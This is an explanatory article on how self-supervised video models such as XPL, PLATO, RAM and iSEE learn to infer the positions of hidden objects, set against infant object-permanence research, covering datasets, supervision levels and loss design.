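# Inferring hidden objects from video without occlusion labels: how self-supervised world models are trained and tested

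## What a hidden object state is and how it can be learned without labels

Inferring hidden objects from video means working out what has happened to an object that the camera can no longer see. For example, a pedestrian walks behind a truck, or someone puts a cup over a ball and slides the cup across the table. Adults keep track of both easily, but a program that reads only the current frame cannot, because neither is visible in it. A car that has to brake for the pedestrian or a robot that has to fetch the ball still needs to estimate where they are.

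The most direct way to teach a program this skill is to give it the correct answers during training. *Learning Object Permanence from Video* (Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on rendered scenes in which every frame was labeled with the target object's true position, even when the object was hidden. An occlusion label is an annotation that marks an object as hidden or gives its position while it is hidden. Rendering software can produce these labels automatically, but people annotating real footage often have to guess because they can't see the hidden object either. Self-supervised models learn without human annotation, using targets that a program computes from the video itself.

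### The parts of a hidden object state

A hidden object state consists of four facts about an object that is out of sight: whether it still exists, which object it is, where it is and how it is moving. A model can get some of these right and others wrong. If a ball keeps rolling behind a screen but a model represents it as standing still where it vanished, the model has the ball's existence and identity right but its position and motion wrong. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests for this distinction by comparing a model's prediction for the hidden region with three rendered versions of the scene: the ball rolls on, the ball has stopped where it was last visible, or the ball is gone.

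A hidden ball keeps its colour and shape, but its position may change with every frame. The models in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (Traub, Becker and colleagues, 2023) and *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) therefore store what an object looks like separately from where it is.

How an object became hidden also affects how to infer its location. Shamsian and colleagues distinguish objects that are occluded (behind something), contained (inside something) and carried (inside something that moves). They argue that these cases call for two kinds of reasoning. To locate a person who has walked behind a bus, a model can extrapolate from the person's earlier motion. That motion is no help if the person has got into a taxi. The model then has to remember which taxi it was and follow it, since the taxi is still visible and gives the person's position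 quite accurately.

### Object permanence in infants

Psychologists who study the same ability in children call it object permanence, which means treating an object as still existing while it is out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget judged when it develops by whether infants search for hidden objects. Infants younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy underneath, and Piaget concluded that the toy no longer existed for them. Other psychologists suspected instead that young infants cannot combine two actions, lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy.

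*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) describes a test that requires infants only to look. Infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box were no longer there. Infants who did not represent the hidden box should have looked longer at the 120-degree swing, because it was new. The 21 infants, aged five months and 12 days on average, instead looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004). In a control experiment, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, and 22 other infants showed no overall preference (p = 0.42). Baillargeon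 and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds represent both the existence and the location of a hidden object.

Researchers have disputed this design, the violation-of-expectation test, ever since. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, pointed out that the impossible swing was also the familiar one, and that infants sometimes prefer familiar sights they have not finished taking in. They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three screen events, then tested each infant on four. How long the infants looked depended on whether an event was novel or familiar, not on whether it was possible. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing. The 1985 control is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because the 180-degree swing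 was just as familiar there. But it does not rule the explanation out, because the control infants who saw that swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

A larger body of data supports using looking time to measure infants' expectations, though it doesn't establish the age at which any particular expectation appears. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infents between three and twelve months old. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at visually new but expected events than at the last familiar one. The two effects varied with different factors, which suggests that surprise isn't only a response to visual novelty. But the studies covered expectations about people's actions as well as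 objects, and the evidence on publication bias was mixed.

Pupil size, a less voluntary measure than looking time, suggests a later age for object permanence, as reported in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, found no reliable general pupil response in nine- to ten-month-olds. Paulus (2022) argues that infant psychologists should abandon the violation-of-expectation method altogether. Depending on the measure, object permanence appears at three months, at nine months, or after the first birthday. AI researchers use the same design but measure a model's prediction error instead of looking time, and the objection about novelty applies to their tests too.

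### Embeddings, slots and world models

A neural network represents an object, an image patch or a whole frame as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. A slot is one of a fixed set of such vectors, each meant to represent one object and follow it from frame to frame. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original method, in which slots compete for the patches of a still image. For every patch, the network computes how well each slot matches it and converts the matches into shares that add up to one, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The network then updates each slot using an average of the patch embeddings, weighted by that slot's shares. Any slot can represent any object, whether a ball or a cone. Later video models start each frame with the slots from the previous frame.

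A Transformer is a network that recomputes each embedding in a set by mixing in information from all the others, with weights that depend on the embeddings. Given the embeddings of thirty frames, it can use the frames before and after an occlusion to fill in those between. XPL, the system in *X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses a Transformer for this purpose. A dynamics model instead predicts the next object embeddings from only the earlier ones, just as someone who saw a ball at position 80 and then at 90 would expect it at 100.

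A world model represents the state of a scene and predicts how that state will change. However, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory found no consensus on what such a model is or what it should predict in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, also requires the state to reflect the consequences of an agent's actions. A model given only video does not meet this condition. In both works, an agent never observes the true state in full. It can instead have a belief, which here means assigning a probability to each possible state and revising those probabilities with every new observation.

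### Where a target can come from

Networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far an output is from a target. The simplest self-supervised loss for video compares each frame with the network's reconstruction of it. While a ball is fully behind a screen, the frame looks the same whether the ball is near the left edge, near the right edge or absent. The loss is therefore the same for every hidden state, and its slope with respect to the hidden position is zero, so training on that frame can't correct the network's estimate of where the ball is.

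In slot models, occluded frames corrupt the hidden object's slot. Paudel and colleagues trace this to a step in which the network rescales each slot's shares of the patches to add up to one. If a hidden ball's slot has only a 1% share of each of four patches, rescaling turns these shares into four weights of 25%, the same weights that a slot with 90% of each patch would get. The slot therefore gets a full-strength update from patches that show the screen, and this overwrites the slot's information about the ball.

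A useful target must therefore come from some other part of the video. Researchers have used three.

A dynamics model can learn how objects move from the ones that are visible. A proposed path for a hidden object can then be judged by how well it follows the learned motion and connects with what the camera saw before and after. If a ball disappears at x=100 and reappears ten frames later at x=200, a path that advances 10 pixels a frame fits the dynamics model throughout, while a path on which the ball ceases to exist and is later created again violates it twice. This is the principle behind XPL. A path can fit the learned motion and still be wrong, since false paths can also be smooth.

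The place where an object reappears gives a firmer check on the model's estimate. The model carries its estimate through the hidden frames without correction, and the loss compares the final estimate with the object's position when it reappears. An earlier tracker, RAM, learned this way using boxes and identities labelled on the visible frames. Paudel and colleagues removed those labels. They connect the idea with the psychologist James Gibson, who held that observers learn from reappearances to tell an occluded object from one that has ceased to exist. The method assumes the model recognises the returning object as the same one. It also checks only the end of the path, and an object that never returns provides no training signal.

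Finally, the training program can withhold part of a video, have the model predict it from the rest, and compare the prediction with what was there. V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, learns this way, predicting embeddings instead of pixels. The target always exists because the camera recorded the withheld part. This is also the approach's weakness, because if the withheld patch shows a screen with a ball behind it, the correct answer is the screen. This training rewards remembering hidden objects only indirectly, when the memory helps to predict something that later becomes visible.

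### One video, several hidden states

All three sources leave some ambiguity, as the following example shows. A ball, treated as a point, moves right at 10 pixels a frame and passes behind a screen that covers x=100 to x=200. Either nothing else is behind the screen, or a block stands at x=140 and the ball bounces off it without losing speed. Dai and colleagues use rendered scenes of this type, in which a ball may rebound from a cube that the viewer has not seen.

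| Frames since the ball vanished | Position with nothing behind the screen | Position with a block at x=140 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 8 | 180 | 100 | 140 |
| 12 | 220 | 60 | 140 |

The two cases produce the same video for the first eight frames, so no method can tell them apart from those frames alone. Suppose the cases are equally likely and a model must predict, at the moment the ball vanishes, where it will be 12 frames later. For a guess g, the expected squared error is ½(220 − g)² + ½(60 − g)², which is smallest at g = 140, where it equals 6,400. A model that always predicts 220 is exactly right half the time, but its expected squared error is 12,800. Training on squared error therefore drives the prediction to x = 140, where the ball is in neither case. The table also shows that the averaged ball does not move from the fourth frame on.

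Changing the loss does not remove the difficulty. Under absolute error, every guess between 60 and 220 does equally well when the odds are even. Once one position is more likely, even at 60:40, it becomes the best guess and the prediction leaves out the other. *Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks* (2017) describes this problem in video prediction, where the average or median of several valid outcomes is often not itself valid. A model that predicts a single embedding can also average two futures. Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, where the average of the two routes runs through the obstacle.

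The alternative is to predict a probability distribution over states. A single bell curve is not enough, because fitting it to the two outcomes gives it a centre at 140 and a standard deviation of 80 pixels, so it is highest where the ball never is. Huang uses a mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994 and which outputs several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. Two curves at 60 and 220, each with a weight of one half and a standard deviation of 5 pixels, give the ball's actual position about 13 times the probability density that the single curve does. In *Branch-JEPA* (2026), the model instead produces a fixed number of weighted candidate futures and never averages them.

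Frames in which the ball doesn't appear can also change the distribution. If the ball had bounced off a block at x=140, it would be back in view at x=90 in the ninth frame. If that frame shows only the screen, the probability of the block falls from one half to zero, and the ball must be at x=190, still out of sight. If the ball does come back on the left, that is evidence of a block that no frame has shown.

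Some ambiguities remain even after an object reappears. Suppose a ball emerges on the right at the expected time. It may be the original ball, or the original may have struck an identical ball behind the screen and stopped, passing on its speed. If the balls are point-like and the collision is perfectly elastic, the two videos match frame for frame. The visible ball has the same position and motion in both cases, but in the second it is a different ball, and the original is still behind the screen.

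## Choosing the training video and counting the supervision

A simulator can settle ambiguities like this one because it stores the position of every object, including those the camera can't see. Some networks train directly on those hidden positions. Others train "without occlusion labels", but the amount of supervision they receive still varies widely. One system receives the outline and identity of every visible object, another receives a picture of the empty scene, and a third receives only the video.

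### Systems that train on hidden positions

A simulator labels an object by projecting its 3D coordinates onto the image. A point X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres above it and Z metres away appears at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the camera's focal length. The formula doesn't depend on what is between the camera and the point, so it locates a hidden ball as exactly as a visible one.

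Shamsian and colleagues used the 3D program Blender in this way to make LA-CATER, a dataset on which other researchers later tested RAM and iSEE. LA-CATER extends an earlier dataset, CATER, and contains about 14,000 ten-second videos, 9,300 of them for training. Each video shows five to ten cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones moving on a plain background. One of them is always a small golden sphere, which the model has to locate in all 300 frames. A cone can cover the sphere and slide away with it, and a larger cone can then cover the first. Every frame has one of four labels.

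| Label | State of the golden sphere | Share of training frames |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | At least partly in view | 63.0% |
| Occluded | Completely hidden behind another object | 3.0% |
| Contained | Under another object and standing still | 29.4% |
| Carried | Under another object and moving with it | 4.5% |

In about four-fifths of the frames where the sphere is hidden, it is inside a container and stays where it is, so a model can do well on average by repeating the last visible position. Paudel and colleagues found 695 occlusions they could score in the test videos, and in 550 of them the sphere moved less than 10 pixels. They kept only 50 of those 550, along with all 145 occlusions in which the sphere moved farther. *Object Permanence Emerges in a Random Walk along Memory*, by Tokmakov, Jabri and colleagues (2022), which introduced RAM, added a version of LA-CATER with a moving camera.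 In that version, an object's last visible position in the image is often wrong even if the object has not moved.

Shamsian and colleagues trained a network called OPNet on these labels. A detector first finds the box of every visible object. A recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame, then gives each object a weight and can put most of the weight on the cone that covers the sphere. A second recurrent network turns the weighted average of the boxes into a predicted box for the sphere. The loss is the distance between the predicted and true boxes in every frame. No label identifies the covering cone, so OPNet learns to pick it out only because doing so improves the predicted box.

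Another version of OPNet was trained with the sphere's position on visible frames only. For the hidden frames, an added loss penalised any change in the predicted box from one frame to the next. This amounts to assuming that hidden objects stay still, but carried spheres move while hidden, and the network's accuracy on them fell by about half.

*Learning to Track with Object Permanence* (Tokmakov, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied the same kind of supervision to street scenes. They trained their tracker, PermaTrack, on simulated driving videos full of pedestrians and cars. They scored its tracking out of 100, using only frames where objects are visible, so estimating the positions of hidden objects raises the score mainly by helping a model recognise them when they return.

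| What PermaTrack trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Visible objects only | 62.4 |
| All hidden objects as well | 62.2 |
| Hidden objects, but only after two visible frames | 65.9 |
| As above, with extrapolated positions instead of true ones | 67.0 |

The labels for all hidden objects did not help, because they included cars that had not yet come into view, which no model could have located. More surprisingly, the extrapolated positions in the last row, which assume that each object keeps its last speed and direction in 3D, made better targets than the true positions. Tokmakov and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks behind a bus stop and stops there. Nothing in the video shows that she has stopped, so a model can't learn to predict her true position.

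RAM gave a similar result on the same simulated videos. It scored 72.0 without any labels for hidden positions and 71.1 when Tokmakov and colleagues trained it on the true positions. The difference is too small to show that the labels do harm, but they evidently added little.

*Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild*, by Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues, deals with the uncertainty by having the model predict more than the target's position. Given the target's outline in the first frame, their system, TCOW, predicts three segmentation masks (sets of pixels) for every frame: one for the target, one for the object in front of it, and one for the outermost container around it. If the model can't locate a toy exactly, it can still mark the box the toy fell into.

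TCOW's training data are simulated scenes of 36 frames, with an "X-ray" mask for every object that marks the pixels it would cover if it were alone in the scene. An object's occlusion is the share of those pixels that are out of view, and an object counts as invisible at 95% or more. Containment doesn't depend on the camera, so it is measured in 3D, as the share of one object's bounding box that lies inside another's.

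Real video rarely comes with labels for hidden objects. Van Hoorick and colleagues annotated 79 real videos by hand, with 2 to 14 masks each, and used them only for testing. Their randomly generated scenes have 180 to 1,188 masks each. Tokmakov and colleagues found no large real tracking dataset that labelled hidden objects consistently, so they trained PermaTrack on 17-frame simulated clips mixed with pairs of real frames. Only the simulated clips had labels for hidden positions. Training on simulated video first and real video afterwards, instead of mixing them, lowered the score for cars on KITTI, a dataset of real driving videos, from 83.3 to 75.7. They attribute the drop to PermaTrack losing its ability to track hidden objects.

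Labelling KITTI's hidden objects would not have solved the problem either. Labels for hidden positions made almost no difference to PermaTrack until it had more than about 75 simulated training videos, and KITTI has only 21 labelled videos.

### What each kind of help gives away

Systems that never train on the positions of hidden objects still differ in what they receive besides colour video. Some need this extra information only during training, while others need it every time they run.

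| System | Extra help in training | Extra help when running | Trains on hidden positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPNet | Boxes and identities | None | Yes |
| PermaTrack | Boxes, identities, visibility, 3D positions | None | Yes, mostly extrapolated |
| TCOW | Visible and X-ray masks, occluders, containers | Target's mask in the first frame | Yes |
| XPL | Depth, masks, identities | Depth, masks, identities | No |
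| RAM | Boxes on visible frames, identities, visibility | None | No |
| Loci-Looped | Background image | Background image | No |
| iSEE | Pretrained image backbone | The same backbone | No |
| V-JEPA | None | None | No |

Masks and identities reveal the most about hidden objects. Dai and colleagues describe XPL as working without explicit occlusion labels, and it never receives a hidden object's position. But its masks come from a segmentation network or the simulator, and each object has a fixed place in the input. If the ball's mask is empty in frames 6 to 9, the program enters a 0 for the ball in those frames, and XPL's Transformer fills in the missing embeddings. The 0 marks the ball as hidden without giving its position, so it supplies half of an occlusion label. Because the ball's place in the input is fixed, XPL also doesn't have to infer that the ball still exists or that the ball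 that reappears is the same one.

Giving a model the objects' identities can also prevent it from finding the right explanation. In one of Dai and colleagues' test scenes, a ball rolls behind a wall with a window, doesn't appear in the window, and comes out on the other side. There may have been two identical balls, one of them behind the far part of the wall from the start. XPL can't reach this explanation because it takes the identities as fixed.

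Depth reveals less, because a depth camera measures the distance to the screen, not to the ball behind it. But that distance does show that the screen is nearer than the spot where the ball vanished, so the screen could be hiding the ball.

RAM's labels also mark hidden frames, because each object's list of positions has an empty entry wherever the object is out of sight. The next position in the list belongs to the same object, so RAM has to learn only where the object went in between, not which object has returned.

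A background image helps a model separate objects from everything else, which it must do before it can remember them. The image contains no information about a hidden object's position. Traub and colleagues call the image the only supervised input to Loci-Looped, which they otherwise describe as fully unsupervised. They criticise PLATO, the system on which XPL builds, for avoiding the separation problem by using ground-truth masks.

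Paudel and colleagues point out that Loci-Looped's released code also uses ground-truth masks. It builds the background by averaging each pixel over the frames in which no object covers it. With a fixed camera, the median of all the frames would often give much the same picture without masks, so the masks may be easy to replace. They are harder to replace when the camera moves, because no single background fits the whole video. Paudel and colleagues had to construct a new one for every frame.

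iSEE uses no labels at all, but it does not learn to see from scratch. Its backbone, the network that turns image patches into embeddings, is a version of DINOv2, which learned from still images without annotation. Paudel and colleagues keep it frozen, meaning that training on video doesn't change it. Still images can't show how an object moves while it is hidden, but good embeddings make it easier to recognise the object when it returns. iSEE also needs a fixed number of slots for each dataset, 11 for LA-CATER and 15 for KITTI, which is a rough hint about how many objects to expect. V-JEPA has neither the backbone nor the slots, and learns its embeddings from the training video itself.

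### Clips in which objects come back

A model trained with less supervision depends more on what its training video contains. If it learns from reappearances, each clip has to show an object both disappearing and returning. SlotContrast, the slot model that iSEE extends, trains on windows of four frames. Paudel and colleagues lengthened them to eight so that an occlusion and the following reappearance could fit in one window.

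The eight-frame windows take every second frame of a 24-frames-per-second video, so they span about 0.6 seconds, whereas the median occlusion in the static-camera test lasts 3.2 seconds. iSEE learns to follow hidden objects in a separate, later stage. Longer clips need more memory, which is also why Tokmakov and colleagues stopped at 17 frames for PermaTrack, less than a second of video.

Real footage may contain too few reappearances to train on. Paudel and colleagues found only 39 occlusions in KITTI in which a car disappeared and came back. To train iSEE's tracking component on KITTI, they made artificial occlusions from stretches where an object stayed visible. They replaced the embeddings of the object's patches with embeddings from elsewhere in the frame, then used the object's position just after the stretch as the target. This method needs no labels and supplies as many examples as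 the video has visible objects. But an object that stayed visible was never inside a container, so a model can't learn about containment or carrying from these examples.

The kind of motion in the clips also matters. Loci-Looped's main training set has 1,000 synthetic videos in which objects cross the scene at constant speed and never collide, so the correct prediction for a hidden object is always that it continues in a straight line.

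### Scenes staged for learning

Dai and colleagues designed their training video much more deliberately. They generated 100,000 scenes with Unreal Engine, a video game engine, in five groups:

- **Control:** a ball rolls across the scene without hitting anything.
- **Collision:** the ball hits a second ball of the same mass and stops, and the second ball rolls on.
- **Blocking:** the ball hits a fixed cube and rolls back.
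- **Permanence:** some of three cubes fall to the floor, where the others already lie.
- **Continuity:** the ball rolls behind a wall with a window in its lower half.

Each group includes scenes with and without a wall. When there is a wall, it rises at the start and at the end of the video. Every event obeys ordinary physics. XPL processes each video as only 15 frames, so an object's disappearance and return always fall within one clip.

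Raising the wall at the start shows what is behind it before the ball arrives. In the earlier example, where the ball may or may not bounce off a block at x=140, this would remove the ambiguity because the block would already have been in view. Raising the wall again at the end shows where everything finished. The model then has a complete view of the scene before and after the hidden frames, and has to work out only what happened in between.

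In the scenes without a wall, a ball hits a cube in full view, where the wall would otherwise stand. XPL's dynamics model can learn from these scenes how a ball rebounds. The scenes also show that the wall has no effect on the ball.

Ordinary video contains visible collisions too, and it shows hidden objects being revealed when people open cupboards or lift lids. But a street camera never films the same pedestrian's walk again without the truck that hid part of it, and it seldom shows the space behind the truck before and after the pedestrian went there. A model trained on such footage would have to apply what it learned from visible events to hidden ones in different surroundings, often without footage that shows whether its inferences were correct.

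Dai and colleagues say they staged the scenes this way to simplify the reasoning. Their test scenes contain the same kinds of event and differ mainly in when the wall rises, so XPL's results don't show that it could learn the same things from ordinary video. The dynamics model's prediction error fell as they increased the number of training scenes. But they report no version of XPL trained without the raised walls or the wall-free scenes, so it is unclear how much of its ability depends on them.

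## Training a Transformer and a dynamics model together: the XPL system

XPL builds on PLATO, an earlier DeepMind system that predicts how objects will move but has no component for inferring what a hidden object is doing. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO's training on 300,000 simulated videos of balls and blocks that roll, fall and collide, sometimes behind a curtain.

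### What PLATO learns about a hidden ball

PLATO receives segmentation masks with each frame and uses them to separate up to eight objects. An encoder turns each object's pixels into an embedding of 16 numbers. A recurrent network takes the embeddings from all the frames so far, computes how the objects affect one another, and predicts every object's embedding in the next frame. The loss is the squared difference between these predictions and the encoder's embeddings of that frame.

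While a ball is completely hidden, its mask is empty and the encoder receives a blank image. Piloto and colleagues found that the encoder represents a blank image as 16 random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. No network can predict random draws, so the best prediction is 0 for all 16 numbers, which leaves an expected squared error of 16. Training therefore pushes PLATO to predict that a ball turns into an empty slot when it goes behind a screen.

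PLATO retains some information about the hidden ball because its input still includes the ball's earlier embeddings, and predicting the ball's return lowers the loss. In one of Piloto and colleagues' tests, a ball rolls behind two pillars and, in the impossible version, never appears in the gap between them. PLATO's prediction error was higher for the impossible videos in 89.1% of the matched sets.

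The embeddings from which PLATO learns physics don't represent hidden objects. If a ball bounces off a cube behind a wall, PLATO trains on a ball that disappears and comes back moving the other way, with an empty slot in place of the cube. Dai and colleagues argue that such incorrect representations make the physics harder to learn.

### Filling in the hidden embeddings

XPL first infers an embedding for each hidden object, and its dynamics model then learns from the completed set. The encoder comes from a variational autoencoder, as in PLATO. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and learns by reconstructing the image from them. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs a bell curve for each number, and a loss term keeps these curves close to a standard bell curve.

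XPL's encoder takes a 128-by-128-pixel image with colour and depth, in which only one object is visible, and produces an embedding of 32 numbers. A clip becomes a grid of 15 frames by 8 objects, with one embedding in each cell. After training the autoencoder, Dai and colleagues freeze it, so later training cannot change the embedding of any object the camera saw.

The first of XPL's two Transformers fills in the cells where an object is hidden. For a given object and frame, let m be 1 if the object is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The completed embedding is

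z̃ = m · z + (1 − m) · T

where z is the encoder's output and T is the Transformer's. A visible object's embedding passes through unchanged. For a hidden object, the program swaps the encoder's noise for a learned placeholder, and the Transformer computes T from the whole grid, including later frames. A ball that is half behind the wall still counts as visible, so its embedding describes only the half that shows. The design comes from Aloe, a model that answers questions about videos and also learned by filling in masked object embeddings, as described in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020).

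The dynamics model is PLATO's recurrent network, applied to the completed grid with 32 numbers per object instead of 16. It has a residual connection, so the network outputs only the change from one frame to the next, and the program adds this to the current embedding. For a ball moving from x=90 to x=100, the network has to output 10. Dai and colleagues present the residual connection as their own addition, although Piloto and colleagues also describe one in PLATO. Without the residual connection, XPL did worse on scenes with collisions and rebounds.

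The first Transformer and the dynamics model, written f_dyn, learn together from a single loss:

L = ‖ f_dyn(z̃ up to frame t) − z̃ at frame t+1 ‖

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two vectors. Each training step adjusts the dynamics model to predict better and the Transformer to produce hidden embeddings that fit the predictions better.

| Order | What Dai and colleagues train | Target | Amount of training |
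|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autoencoder | The image of each object | 472,000 steps of 300 images |
| 2 | First Transformer and dynamics model | The next frame's embeddings, observed or inferred | 32,000 steps of 500 clips |
| 3 | Second Transformer | The embeddings of a withheld object | Not reported |

With 100,000 training scenes, the second stage goes through the whole set about 160 times.

### Why the hidden embeddings do not collapse

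This loss carries a well-known risk because part of its target is the system's own output. A network that produces both the prediction and the target can reduce the loss to zero by giving every frame the same embedding and always predicting that embedding. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) describes this solution and notes that it is useless, because the embeddings no longer distinguish one state from another.

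The usual way to prevent collapse is to treat the target as fixed when calculating how to change the network. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in experiments on small random environments, the embeddings began to collapse without this step, or when the predictor was no longer kept at its optimum. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fixed targets have been proved to prevent collapse, at least for linear encoders.

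Dai and colleagues describe no such step for the completed embeddings. XPL's protection comes from the frozen encoder, which fixes the embeddings of everything visible. Suppose a ball is hidden in frames 6 to 9 of a 15-frame clip. The loss compares 14 pairs of neighbouring frames:

| Ball in the two frames | Pairs | Latest input | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, then visible | 9 | Observed | Observed |
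| Visible, then hidden | 1 | Observed | Inferred |
| Hidden, then hidden | 3 | Inferred | Inferred |
| Hidden, then visible | 1 | Inferred | Observed |

The Transformer controls both sides of the comparison in only three pairs, and these lie between two embeddings that it cannot change.

To see how this affects the loss, suppose the embedding is just one number, the ball's position. The ball moves 10 pixels per frame, is last visible at x=100 in frame 5, and reappears at x=150 in frame 10. Suppose also that the dynamics model has already learned from visible frames to add 10 per frame.

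| Inferred positions in frames 6 to 9 | Error on entering | Errors while hidden | Error on returning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 120, 130, 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 110 | 30 | 140 | 280 |

A constant gives a high loss here because the ball has to jump to it and back. However, this calculation holds the dynamics model fixed, while XPL trains it too. The dynamics model could learn that a ball reaching the wall jumps to 0, stays there for four frames and then jumps to x=150. Its input includes the wall's embedding and the ball's earlier ones, so it has the information to predict both jumps. The constant 0 would then also have a loss of zero. Training pushes PLATO towards much the same solution. The frozen encoder therefore rules out one constant for every frame, but it doesn't strictly rule out a constant for the hidden frames.

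That outcome is unlikely because the dynamics model learns ordinary motion from the visible frames and from the scenes without a wall. It can reuse what it has learned if the hidden path is smooth, whereas jumps would require a separate rule for balls near walls.

The residual connection also helps early in training. If the untrained network's outputs are small, it predicts almost no change, and the loss is the sum of the distances between neighbouring embeddings. This sum is 50 for the smooth path and for a ball that waits at x=100 and then jumps to x=150, but 250 for a ball that goes to 0 and back. Early training should therefore keep the hidden embeddings between the two visible ones. Once the dynamics model has learned to add 10, the smooth path has the lowest loss of the three.

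An object that never returns is much less constrained, because the last row of the first table no longer applies, and only that row compares an inferred embedding with a later observation. If the dynamics model always adds 10, inferring that a hidden ball rolls on gives a loss of 0, and inferring that it stops at x=100 gives a loss of 10 for every hidden frame. But if the dynamics model learns that balls stop behind walls, inferring that the ball stops also gives a loss of 0. Any hidden path has a loss of 0 if the dynamics model can predict it from the earlier frames, so XPL's inference depends on what it has learned from objects that did return.

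This problem hardly arises in XPL's training, because the wall rises at the end of each clip, but it would matter more in use. The first Transformer normally infers where a hidden ball was after receiving the frames in which it reappears. A car that has to brake for a pedestrian behind a truck doesn't have those frames yet, so XPL would have to estimate the pedestrian's position in the situation its loss constrains least.

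An earlier system, described in *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (Riochet, Sivic and colleagues, 2020), avoided inferred targets by setting the training loss to zero wherever an object was hidden. Its recurrent network learned to predict up to eight further positions of each object from its first two. On a new video, the system keeps an object's predicted position when no detection matches it. It then refines all the positions with 1,000 steps of gradient descent on a weighted sum of a physics loss, which measures departures from the predicted motion, and a rendering loss, which compares the masks implied by the positions with the observed ones. While an object is fully hidden, the physics loss alone determines its estimated position. On simulated balls filmed at a low angle, the estimates stayed within 20 pixels of the true positions, the diameter of the smallest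 ball, in 90.1% of cases over 30 frames, against 59.7% for straight-line extrapolation. On IntPhys, a benchmark of possible and impossible videos, the system misjudged 19% of cases in which an object vanished while hidden, against 52% for an earlier model. When objects jumped to a new place while hidden, it was wrong 47% of the time, close to chance. Riochet and colleagues trained the IntPhys version on true positions and masks, which is more supervision than Dai and colleagues used.

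### Proposing objects that never appear

The first Transformer can only handle an object that appears in at least one frame. In some of Dai and colleagues' test videos, a ball rolls behind a wall and comes back out on the same side, and the wall never rises. The natural explanation is a cube behind the wall, but it appears in none of the 15 frames. XPL has a second Transformer for such cases.

Dai and colleagues train the network by removing one of the eight object slots at random from the whole clip and having the network reconstruct it from the other seven. If they remove a cube that a ball rebounds off, the ball's path still shows roughly where the cube was. The target is the removed slot's embedding, as completed by the first Transformer, so in most frames the network learns from something the camera recorded. Sometimes the removed slot is empty, which teaches the network that a scene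 may have no missing object. At test time, the program chooses one slot that is empty throughout and has the network fill it, so XPL can propose at most one object that it has never observed.

The other objects provide evidence about only some of the missing object's properties, and they provide none about a cube that no ball touches. Dai and colleagues colour their objects at random, so a ball's rebound can't show whether the cube it hit was red or green. A network trained on squared error would probably produce an average of the possible colours, for the same reason that it averages possible positions.

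The second Transformer can also learn regularities unrelated to physics. The training scenes with falling cubes always contain exactly three cubes, so the network could learn to add a third whenever it receives two. This rule would be correct throughout Dai and colleagues' data but wrong in most other settings.

Causal-JEPA (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a more recent model, trains in a similar way but for a different purpose. During training, whole slots are removed from a short stretch of video, leaving only each slot's embedding in the earliest frame to identify the missing object. The network predicts the missing and future embeddings, and the loss is the squared distance between its predictions and the output of a frozen encoder. On CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, training with up to four of seven slots removed raised accuracy on "what if" questions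 from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different encoder, removing two slots worked best, and removing four lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 34.1%. The gains suggest that withholding objects teaches a network more about how they interact. They don't show that it can follow hidden objects, because Nam and colleagues remove slots only in training and give the network the full history when they test it. The removed objects are also mostly visible in the video, so the network seldom has to infer what happened behind something. *Do-JEPA* (2026) also objects that removing a slot changes the predictor's input but not what happens in the scene. Its alternative is to run a simulator twice from the same state, with different actions, and train the model to predict the difference between the outcomes.

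### What the decoded scenes show

XPL's decoder can show what the Transformers inferred. It turns each object's 32 numbers back into colours and depths, and the program normally assembles a frame by showing the nearest object at each pixel. Dai and colleagues leave out the wall and decode everything else, which produces a picture of the scene behind it. They show selected clips but give no average error for the hidden positions, although the simulator stores the true positions. Others could measure this error using the trained networks and the code that draws the pictures, which Dai and colleagues have released.

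Early in training, XPL's pictures show little behind the wall. The hidden objects gradually appear, though they still don't fully match the true scene. PLATO's pictures never show them. Dai and colleagues trained PLATO for 32,000 steps, the same as XPL, using about a tenth as many clips as Piloto and colleagues used for the original. Longer training would probably not have helped, because PLATO's training target for a hidden object is a blank.

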